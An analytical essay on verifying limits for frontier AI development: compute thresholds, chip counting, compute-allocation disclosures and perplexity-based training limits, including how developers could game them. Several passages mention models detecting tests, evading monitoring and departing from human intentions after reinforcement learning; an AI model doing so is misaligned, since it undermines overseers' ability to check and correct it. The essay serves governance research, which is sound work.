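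Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today. The table shows how much it would need later if methods kept improving at each rate, and when that amount would fall below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years | Below 10^25 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
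| 20 times | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 9 months |

At the central rate, a model trained three years from now with just under 10^26 FLOP would be as capable as a model trained today with 216 times as much. A treaty with a fixed limit of 10^26 FLOP would therefore permit much more capable models every year, even if every party complied.

Nobody knows whether the past rate will continue, and an average over benchmarks may not apply to a specific danger such as designing a pathogen. But even the lowest rate in the table makes a fixed threshold obsolete sooner than any rule in the strategic treaties. New START counted each bomber as one warhead for 15 years, and the number of weapons a bomber could carry did not grow sixfold each year during that time.

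### Lowering the threshold

One answer is to lower the threshold on a schedule. To keep up with sixfold yearly gains, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. The last figure is below the 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP in the Commission's H100 example, for a model with only one billion parameters. A rule meant for a handful of companies would then apply to small models that many organisations can train. If the gains were only threefold a year, the threshold would be eight times too low after three years.

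Developers' growing spending on computation creates pressure in the other direction. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from about 20 at the end of 2024. A regulator that wants to watch only the most advanced models would have to raise the threshold.

Drafters therefore have to decide what the threshold should track. If they fear a fixed capability, such as skill at cyberattacks, the threshold should fall as methods improve. If they want to cover the most advanced models at any given time, it should usually rise with the largest training runs. The EU has chosen the second approach. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission does not treat this as a fixed level. California also wants its definition to follow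 the frontier. But a model that was dangerous in 2026 will be just as dangerous in 2029, even if others have overtaken it, unless defences have improved.

The EU and California also have different ways of changing their thresholds. The Commission can adjust the EU threshold through delegated acts, which add to a law without the full legislative procedure. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an early draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but the legislature removed this power. The state's Department of Technology must instead recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether outsiders could verify which developers are covered, which they can't currently do from developers' own estimates. At a sixfold gain a year, a recommendation the legislature took 12 months to adopt would be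 out of date by a factor of six.

### Adding other criteria

Legislators have also combined computation thresholds with financial ones. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning such a model. SB 53 uses the developer's revenue instead of training cost, and only to decide which developers have the heavier duties.

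Financial criteria are easier to audit than counts of operations, and they spare small companies, but they do not help with efficient models. If a law covers only models that required both a large amount of computation and a large cost, the cost condition can only remove models from its scope. To cover a capable model that was cheap to train, the law needs an alternative criterion, such as the European Commission's power to designate models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

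Thomson's final training run cost less than $450,000 by its developers' estimate. On their own set of benchmarks, it raised the average score from 73.0 for the original Qwen model to 78.5, one point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The set leans towards legal and tax work, and Thomson was far behind Opus 4.8 in coding. Even so, Thomson Reuters reached this level by starting with a free model and adding less than 1% of the computation in California's threshold. Counting only the computation Thomson Reuters added would have badly underestimated the model's capability.

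### Computation as a first filter

The strongest case for compute thresholds is the more modest one that they can be used to choose models for closer examination. Heim and Koessler proposed using them this way and relying on the examination to determine how dangerous a model is. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to benchmark and there are no incidents to report. The EU threshold also serves as a first screen, since a developer can rebut the presumption it creates with evidence of the model's actual capabilities.

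A filter should be set low, because the developer of a model caught by mistake has to do some paperwork and tests, while a dangerous model that falls below the threshold isn't examined under that rule at all. On this argument, 10^25 is a better choice than 10^26, even if it covers a few hundred models by 2028. Anthropic's disclosure is also a weaker objection to a filter set at 10^25 than to California's, which would have missed some of the most advanced models of 2026.

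The argument does not apply to a hard cap, which would allow everything below the line and prohibit everything above it. Under such a cap, efficiency gains would raise the permitted capability every year. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post making a related point by a researcher at METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The researcher preferred to measure how well a model predicts text, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

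A filter also depends on developers counting honestly. The Commission can demand a developer's records and fine it for failing to notify. A rival government can do neither, so it would need evidence it could collect itself, such as the number of chips in a data centre.

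## Counting chips and what they are used for

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre. A treaty could limit the number of chips, or use the count to check what a developer declares about its training runs. Either way, the parties need a common unit, because one of Nvidia's 2026 chips does as much arithmetic per second as a dozen of its 2020 chips.

### Converting chips to a common unit

Forecasters and treaty drafters often count chips in H100-equivalents, meaning a chip's peak speed divided by that of an Nvidia H100. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* uses this unit for the world's whole stock of AI chips, arguing that processing speed matters most for training and is a strong proxy for inference performance. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, is an exception. It has about 15% of the H100's processing speed but faster access to memory, and memory speed often limits inference.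 H100-equivalents therefore understate how useful H20s are for inference.

American export controls use a different unit, total processing performance. This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on, for whichever format gives the highest result. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824. It does 8-bit operations twice as fast, so that format gives the same result.

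The two units give the same result for chips like the H100 but not for Nvidia's Rubin, which gains much more speed from 8-bit arithmetic. The table uses rounded peak speeds, with 17,500 trillion operations per second for Rubin's 8-bit speed.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion per second) | H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed | Total processing performance | H100-equivalents by total processing performance |
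|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 0.32 | 4,992 | 0.32 |
| H100 | 989 | 1 | 15,824 | 1 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 2.28 | 36,000 | 2.28 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 4.04 | 140,000 | 8.85 |
| 1,000 of each | | about 7,600 | about 197 million | about 12,400 |

The same 4,000 chips count as 7,600 H100-equivalents by one method and 12,400 by the other. The 63% difference comes entirely from the Rubins. The first figure is better if developers train in 16-bit arithmetic, and the second if they train in 8-bit. The parties could agree on a ratio for each type of chip and list it in an annex, much as START I assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, but they would have to add new chips nearly every year.

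### A draft treaty with a limit of 16 chips

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risk of human extinction from AI, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would postpone AI much more intelligent than humans, potentially for decades.

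The draft would limit both computation and chips. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The Strict Threshold is a tenth of the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and some existing models exceed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. They chose a low figure because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the threshold too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

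The chip limit supports the ban on large runs better than it supports the monitoring of smaller ones. At half their peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.8 × 10^20 FLOP a day. They would need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 15 days to reach 10^22, so a lawful unmonitored cluster could complete a run that should have had approval. To prevent this with a chip limit alone, the drafters would have to set it so low that it covered ordinary office servers.

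The choice of unit matters even at this scale. AI servers commonly hold eight chips. A server with eight H100s is well within the limit, but one with eight B200s counts as 18 H100-equivalents and would have to move to a monitored facility. Two Rubins count as eight H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed and almost 18 by total processing performance, so the conversion rule would determine whether a university could keep them in its own building.

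Better methods would erode these limits too, so Scher and colleagues also propose a ban on some research on algorithms. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, one of the group, had already estimated the computing power that went into developing 36 innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He concluded that caps on computing power alone were unlikely to change the pace of such innovation dramatically. Nobody can count research the way they count chips, so the coalition would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and similar sources to enforce the research ban.

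### What inspectors could do today

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement methods in eight proposals for international AI agreements, including the MIRI draft. It sorts the methods by whether they track new chips, find existing ones, or check what chips in monitored facilities are being used for.

| Task | Possible with current means | Missing or unproven |
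|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | Following each chip from the factory to a registered facility, and halting production at factories that inspectors cannot track | A defence against small hidden factories, if these ever become able to make useful chips |
| Finding existing chips | Satellites, power consumption, sales records, informants | Reliable detection of small sites |
| Checking use | Inspectors and cameras on site, or switching the chips off and confirming that they stay off | Tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chip, and proof that a declared training run is the one that took place |

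New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is already technically feasible, but they don't consider political obstacles, such as a government refusing to let foreign inspectors into its factories.

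Checking how chips are used is harder while they keep running. Cutting their power reliably prevents training, but governments would be more likely to accept an agreement that let permitted work continue. The MIRI draft starts with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, while the coalition develops mechanisms inside the chips that can distinguish training from inference. *Six Layers of Verification* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, another of the eight proposals, combines checks inside the chips with monitoring devices outside them and information from staff and whistleblowers. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, half of the proposals include both on-chip and off-chip checks. It is not yet known whether off-chip devices could cover older chips that have no built-in security.

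Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. That much power runs roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, 625 times the MIRI limit for an unmonitored cluster. At half speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the Strict Threshold in 56 hours. A site with 1,000, which satellites might miss, would take a little over three weeks.

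Sales records help to fill the gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has located facilities that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could probably find more. But the parties to a treaty would face the same problem as those to the CFE Treaty, under which equipment was moved or left out before the first inspection. If tracking of new chips worked, inspectors would only have to search for hidden stocks once, when the agreement began, but every later count would depend on that search.

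### Counting by use

A data centre full of chips may be training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A treaty that capped chips would restrict both. Some researchers instead propose letting companies keep their chips but limiting how much computing power goes into improving AI.

This is one form of pacing, which means deliberately delaying the development of AI systems of a given capability. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that delaying large training runs would not be enough, because researchers would go on finding better methods through smaller experiments. Those improvements could all arrive at once when the large runs resumed, and a rival might steal them in the meantime. Lifland therefore wants to limit total research computation, which requires companies to report what they use their chips for.

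In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) set out a procedure for producing these reports, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures. They and Lifland published their work through the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

The count starts with a log in which a company would record every job run on its chips, including the chip type, the number of chip-hours and who ran it. For a research job, the log would also include the code and datasets, and links to any further jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, it would list the model, the amount of text processed and whether the results were used in training.

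The company would then convert the chip-hours to H100-equivalents. The conversion can change the result as much as the classification of the jobs. Suppose a company runs the 4,000 chips in the first table all day, using the 1,000 Rubins for research and the rest to serve customers. Research takes 25% of the unweighted chip-hours, 53% if the chips are weighted by 16-bit speed, and 71% if they are weighted by total processing performance. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their conversion ratios, but nobody could compare the resulting figures if each company still chose its own ratios.

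Next, AI systems and human reviewers would classify each job as capabilities work or something else. Capabilities work includes running experiments to improve algorithms, preparing training data, training better models, and using models inside the company to support any of these. The company would also estimate how much of its capacity was idle, including spare machines and new racks not yet in service.

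Larsen and Dean suggest publishing the result every two weeks, with an explanation of the method and an estimate of the error. Each report would also describe a sample of perhaps 30 projects the company had classed as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be in the sample. Suppose 10% of the computation in that class was really capabilities work. A sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project 1 − 0.9^30 = 96% of the time. If only 2% was misclassified, the chance would be 45% for each report, but there would be 26 reports a year. But the company would write the descriptions, so an outside auditor would have to compare them with the logs.

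Larsen and Dean illustrate a disclosure with shares for an imaginary company, before and after it moves computing power away from capabilities research.

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, not used for training | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, results used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
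| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Counted as capabilities work** | **66%** | **20%** |

The second column lists a total of 20% for capabilities work, which implies the 1% in the second row. Customer conversations that the company later trains on count as capabilities work, even though they began as a service. The EU has a similar rule for synthetic data.

### What a 15% cap would do

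The illustration stops at 20%, but Larsen and Dean also discuss a cap of 15%. They roughly estimate that this cap, if it began in January 2027, would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", by which they mean a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems improve their successors. They don't think a year would be enough to make AI safe, so governments would have to use it to agree on something more durable. The MIRI treaty is one of the options Larsen and Dean suggest.

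Capping the percentage of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities work does not limit the total amount it can use for that work. A company with a million H100-equivalents that cut capabilities work from 66% to 15% would go from using 660,000 for that work to 150,000. If it then expanded its total capacity 4.4 times, it could lawfully use 660,000 again. AI 2027 forecasts that the world's AI computing power will grow by a factor of 2.25 each year. A company that grew at that rate would return to 660,000 after 22 months, and the leading companies have been growing faster than the world as a whole. The company would still have less computing power for capabilities work than it would have had without the cap, so the cap could delay its progress, but a long agreement would need a percentage that falls over time or a limit in H100-equivalents.

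Larsen and Dean concede that the basic procedure would not hold up against a company with a strong reason to cheat. They argue that further auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even then. If that means six percentage points of a company's total computation, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. An error of that size would hardly matter when telling a company at 66% from one at 15%, but it would matter a good deal in a dispute between two companies that both claimed to be at the limit. The 6% figure is also an estimate for a system that nobody has built, and Larsen and Dean say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

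### Which work improves capabilities

The classification step is the hardest part to write down. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful for programming. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Taken literally, that could cover a large part of safety research. They admit that a precise definition is difficult, but argue that the exact boundary doesn't matter much as long as companies cannot make large gains in capability with work outside it.

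Westover and Sheffield (2026) work out the boundary in more detail in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want a definition under which cutting capabilities work slows progress even if companies relabel their projects to avoid the limit. They also want reasonable experts to apply the definition in the same way, even if they disagree about how useful a given project is.

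Westover and Sheffield point out that counting everything an AI company does would meet all these conditions. They exempt some work so that companies could spend their remaining computing power on safety, and because public access to models would spread both the benefits and knowledge of what the models can do. But they would consider dropping those exemptions if experts could not agree on what counts as "narrow safety activities" or "narrow product development".

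In doubtful cases they would rather count too much than too little. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power, a cap of 15 on capabilities research, and 10 units of work that might or might not improve capabilities. If the doubtful work counts, the company has only five units left for research that clearly improves capabilities, and it may drop some useful safety projects. If the doubtful work does not count, up to 25 units could go into improving capabilities, two-thirds more than the cap intends. SALT II's negotiators made the same choice in their type rule for MIRVs.

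The drawback is that research that serves both purposes has to compete with ordinary capabilities work for space under the cap. That seems acceptable for a delay of a year or so, but over a decade it could hold back the safety research the delay was supposed to allow.

Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little computation as negligible. This keeps the paperwork manageable, and such projects would add little to a count of chip-hours. The assumption is weaker when applied to AI progress, because Barnett's doubts about caps on computing power suggest that some important ideas may come from experiments too small to matter in the total.

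### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has begun to publish numbers of this kind. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the main AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. Days later the company released three measurements that could help outsiders track a slowdown, including how it divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

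Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July, and research driven by AI systems took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These are shares of research compute only. In Larsen and Dean's example, non-capabilities work takes 4 of the 68 percentage points that go to research, also about 6%, though the two sources may classify work differently. Some of the other 94% of Anthropic's research may be product development, which Westover and Sheffield would leave out, so it should not all be counted as capabilities work.

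Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives a different split, based on money. The company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports an estimate that most of this went on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers. This fits the imaginary company, which used 21% of its compute to serve customers. But dollars are a poor substitute for chip-hours. If a company rents the same chip for $2 an hour from one supplier and $3 from another, it can change the dollar split by moving jobs between them.

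One week is also a short period, particularly when a company can choose which week to publish. Anthropic presents the figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* as a snapshot and expects them to shift if developers coordinate on pacing. It plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Companies face legal penalties for misstatements in financial filings, and Larsen and Dean want allocation reports to carry similar liability. They would start by including the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation.

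### Private customers and missing chips

Some customers use AI services under terms that forbid the provider to keep their text, so an auditor cannot read what the model did for them. Under Larsen and Dean's scheme, the log would still include the customer's account, the model, the chips and the amount of text, which would help reveal unusual patterns but not the purpose of the work. The problem would grow as the policy succeeded, because in their example serving customers rises to 51% of all computation. If a tenth of that were really capabilities research, the error would be five percentage points, nearly as large as the 6% they hope to achieve.

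The work could also pass between companies. Lifland notes that auditors would have to make sure a company was not bringing back research done with its publicly available models, or using a competitor's models for its own research. Larsen and Dean suggest that each report include an explicit statement that the company is not doing this or anything similar. They don't expect such statements to stop every false report, but they think executives who could be liable for the statements would check their own companies more carefully.

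Chips missing from the log are a separate problem. Lifland divides verification into checking that the computing power auditors can see is used as declared, and checking that there is no other computing power. Even a perfect audit of the first kind can get the share used for capabilities research wrong. Suppose a company logs a million H100-equivalents, correctly reports that 15% of them are used for capabilities research, and has another 100,000 that it does not log. If it uses all of those for capabilities research too, the true figure is 250,000 out of 1.1 million, or 23%, and the company has used two-thirds more computing power for this research than it declared.

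Ownership records alone would not show how many chips a company uses, because some AI developers mainly rent their capacity from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore estimates the computing power that each leading developer uses. An auditor would need records from the cloud companies as well as the developers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best-funded developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, although their share was rising. Disclosures from those developers alone would miss the rest of the world's chips, including those of any state or company that had decided not to take part.

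## Counting capability by a model's prediction error

Chips and training runs are inputs, and better methods let developers get more capability from the same inputs every year. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing limits instead on how well a model predicts text it has never seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of data. On that view, anyone following AI progress should track how much the predictors improve.

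### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki called for "common limits" based on perplexity, a measure of prediction error, and on other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, and later limits would follow. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. He expects today's main auditing methods to work less well as models improve, and models to detect tests more often.

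He did not propose a number, but the passage reproduced in the forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) gives a range of log-perplexity, about 0.68–0.70, in which he expects "further transformative capabilities". He does not know what they will be and thinks today's tests may not cover them. When critics raised technical problems, three OpenAI employees replied that the company was not making a specific proposal.

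The milestone is as undefined as the limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the post, wrote that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. If developers can lift a limit only by meeting a condition nobody can test, they will either keep the limit forever or argue about whether they have met the condition.

### How to calculate log-perplexity

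A language model gives every possible next token a probability. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the whole test text:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Take Raschka's sentence "I really like chocolate", and suppose that each word is one token and the model gives the last three words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1:

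−ln 0.2 = 1.609, −ln 0.5 = 0.693, −ln 0.1 = 2.303

L = (1.609 + 0.693 + 2.303) / 3 = 1.535

Developers also call L the pretraining loss. Perplexity is e^L, here about 4.6, so the model's predictions are as uncertain as a pick among 4.6 equally likely words. A lower loss means better predictions, so a developer would break a limit by going below it.

A log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model gives the right token an average probability (a geometric mean) of 37%. At 0.76 the average is 47%, and in Pachocki's range of 0.68–0.70 it is about 50%.

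When a developer finds a more efficient method of pretraining, the model's loss falls even if the number of operations stays the same, so the gain brings the developer closer to a limit on loss.

Loss depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.51 every time. Its top guess is always right, and its loss is 0.67. A second model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 in nine cases out of ten and 0.01 in the tenth. Its top guess is wrong 10% of the time, but its loss is only 0.47.

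### OpenAI's figures and the acceleration in 2026

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models, each measured before reinforcement learning and on the same held-out text from the company's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

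The evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A developer whose model has a log-perplexity of 0.76 would reach 0.70 in under five months at the newer rate, compared with two years and nine months at the older one.

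METR left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit and discussed what further data would help interpret the change. The fit needs care because two joined lines have four adjustable numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break), and there are only a dozen or so points, most from the years when little changed. The fit also uses release dates, which can come months after pretraining ends.

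Even if the break is real, it may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks METR should have included a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have made further quick gains with computing power it had previously been unable to use well. If so, some of the steep slope is OpenAI catching up, and progress should slow once it has used up the backlog. gw treats this as the default hypothesis but doesn't claim it is definitely true.

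The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out text. He also mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens.

### Converting between tokenisers

A tokeniser is the program that splits text into tokens, and each company has its own. Davidmanheim objected that Anthropic's tokeniser produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models have a lower error per token and would seem closer to any common limit than they are.

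*The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT*, from Playcode, counted the tokens in a 2,888-character file of computer code. The file came to 681 tokens with the tokeniser for GPT-5 models, 788 with Gemini 3 Flash's and 1,178 with Anthropic's newest.

The remedy is to divide the total error by a quantity that does not depend on the tokeniser, such as the number of bytes in the text:

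bits per byte = L × (tokens ÷ bytes) ÷ ln 2

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts natural logarithms to bits. Suppose two models read Playcode's file, in which each character takes one byte. Model A splits the file into tokens the way GPT-5 does, and model B the way Anthropic's newest tokeniser does.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Tokens in the file | 681 | 1,178 |
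| Total error (log-perplexity × tokens) | 544.8 | 589.0 |
| Total error in bits | 786 | 850 |
| Bits per byte | 0.272 | 0.294 |

Model B appears much better than model A when error is measured per token, but it is the weaker predictor. If a treaty set an error limit of 0.70 per token for everyone, model A could improve until it reached 0.238 bits per byte, while model B would have to stop at 0.412.

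The OpenAI employees who answered Davidmanheim said that adjusting for this was not hard, and the arithmetic is indeed simple. But a single agreed ratio, which might work for a type of chip, would not work here because the ratio varies with the text. Anthropic's newest tokeniser produces 1.73 times as many tokens as GPT-5's on this code file but only about 1.4 times as many on English prose. A limit of 0.70 per OpenAI token would become 0.50 per Anthropic token at the prose ratio and 0.40 at the code ratio. The parties would have to compute bits per byte on the actual test text.

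### The test text and who runs the test

A model's loss also depends on the text used to test it. One criticism of OpenAI's chart is that its recent models were trained with more emphasis on code, so a test made of code would exaggerate their overall progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured 19 publicly downloadable models on nine datasets, grouped into web text, code and a miscellaneous mix. The three groups gave similar results, but individual datasets agreed less well, which is a reason to average over several datasets when setting a limit.

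Ivanov used only text written after the models' training data ended, so none of the models could have memorised it. If the test text stays fixed, later models may have been trained on it. Suppose a model's true loss is 0.74, but 5% of the test text has leaked into its training data and the model predicts that part perfectly. The measured loss falls to 0.74 × 0.95 = 0.70, and the model appears to have entered Pachocki's range. The parties can prevent this by using new text each year, but they then have to test the old models on the new text to keep results comparable across years.

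An accidental leak of test data would count against the developer. A developer that wanted to evade the limit would try to make its model's loss worse, the opposite of what companies usually want from a test. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable.

A developer could also raise a model's measured loss with a subtler change. Suppose it alters a model with a loss of 0.68 to give one token in 200 a probability of one in a billion. Each of those tokens has an error of 20.7, so the average rises to about 0.78. The parties could cap the error that any one token contributes. With a cap of 5, the same change would raise the loss only to about 0.70. A developer could still add smaller errors to more tokens, or leave text resembling the test out of the training data.

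Stein-Perlman thinks it is surely easy to raise perplexity with only trivial harm to the capabilities a developer cares about. Davidmanheim replied that pretraining perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, though he agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivially easy. Keeping the test text secret is therefore important, because a developer that does not know it would have to damage the model's predictions more widely.

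Each company now chooses the text and runs the test itself. OpenAI's test text is private code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. In an agreement between rivals, each side could contribute secret text and watch the test run on a sealed computer that reports only the average error, much as New START's inspectors used a navigation receiver that they had tested and sealed. Each side would also need to know that it was testing the right model. A cryptographic fingerprint of the file containing the model's parameters could identify it, as serial numbers identified New START's missiles. But reinforcement learning changes the parameters, so the pretrained model's fingerprint would not match that of the product customers use. If a developer trains in a single stage, there may be no separate pretrained model to test.

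### Anthropic's reply

Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own figures. Kaplan did so on 4 December, in the same post that discussed the company's training compute. He welcomed the proposal and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He considers loss "an excellent research tool", partly because it lets researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained useful as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

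Anthropic also tests on its own code. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan says that readers can compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves, not their levels. Slopes per token also need to be converted between the companies' tokens. With the token counts from Playcode's file, a fall of 0.156 a year per OpenAI token would appear as a fall of only 0.090 a year per Anthropic token.

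Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's own composite index of capability, and oaoage reproduces the figures. The three Claude models had almost the same loss.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 130 |
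| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Loss also does not reflect what a model gains by reasoning at length before it answers, since that reasoning does not lower it.

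The second drawback is that developers could game the measure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, says Kaplan thinks they could raise a model's prediction error by changing how they train it, without weakening the model and at almost no cost.

Finally, a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each a set of tasks with a way to score attempts. The company has evidence that flawed environments helped cause some recent incidents.

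Ivanov's results suggest that a cap on loss alone could at most halve the rate of progress. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (range 35–75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best downloadable models were improving. Ivanov thinks such a cap might still be worth having.

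The estimate of half is probably optimistic. Ivanov's models came from developers who were free to improve both stages of training, whereas developers under a cap would focus entirely on the second. OpenAI released o3 about 11 months after GPT-4o, with almost the same loss, and the score rose by 22 points, more than three times Ivanov's rate. That gain may not be repeated, because it came when developers first worked out how to train reasoning models, and the comparison is inexact because Anthropic's index is not identical to Epoch's. Lorica notes that developers could also keep improving their pretraining methods during the delay, which is the problem Lifland saw with delaying large training runs.

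Kaplan would keep loss as one of several measures, alongside a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The other three are closer to the dangers that worry both companies, but they are harder to define. Kaplan's stated aim is to avoid AI systems improving their successors without human oversight. Two laboratories could agree on a model's bits per byte to several decimal places, but they have no comparable procedure for measuring how much AI speeds up a company's research.

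### Composite capability scores

The first of Kaplan's additional measures would probably be a score like the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers finished models, so it includes the gains from reinforcement learning. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the formula:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

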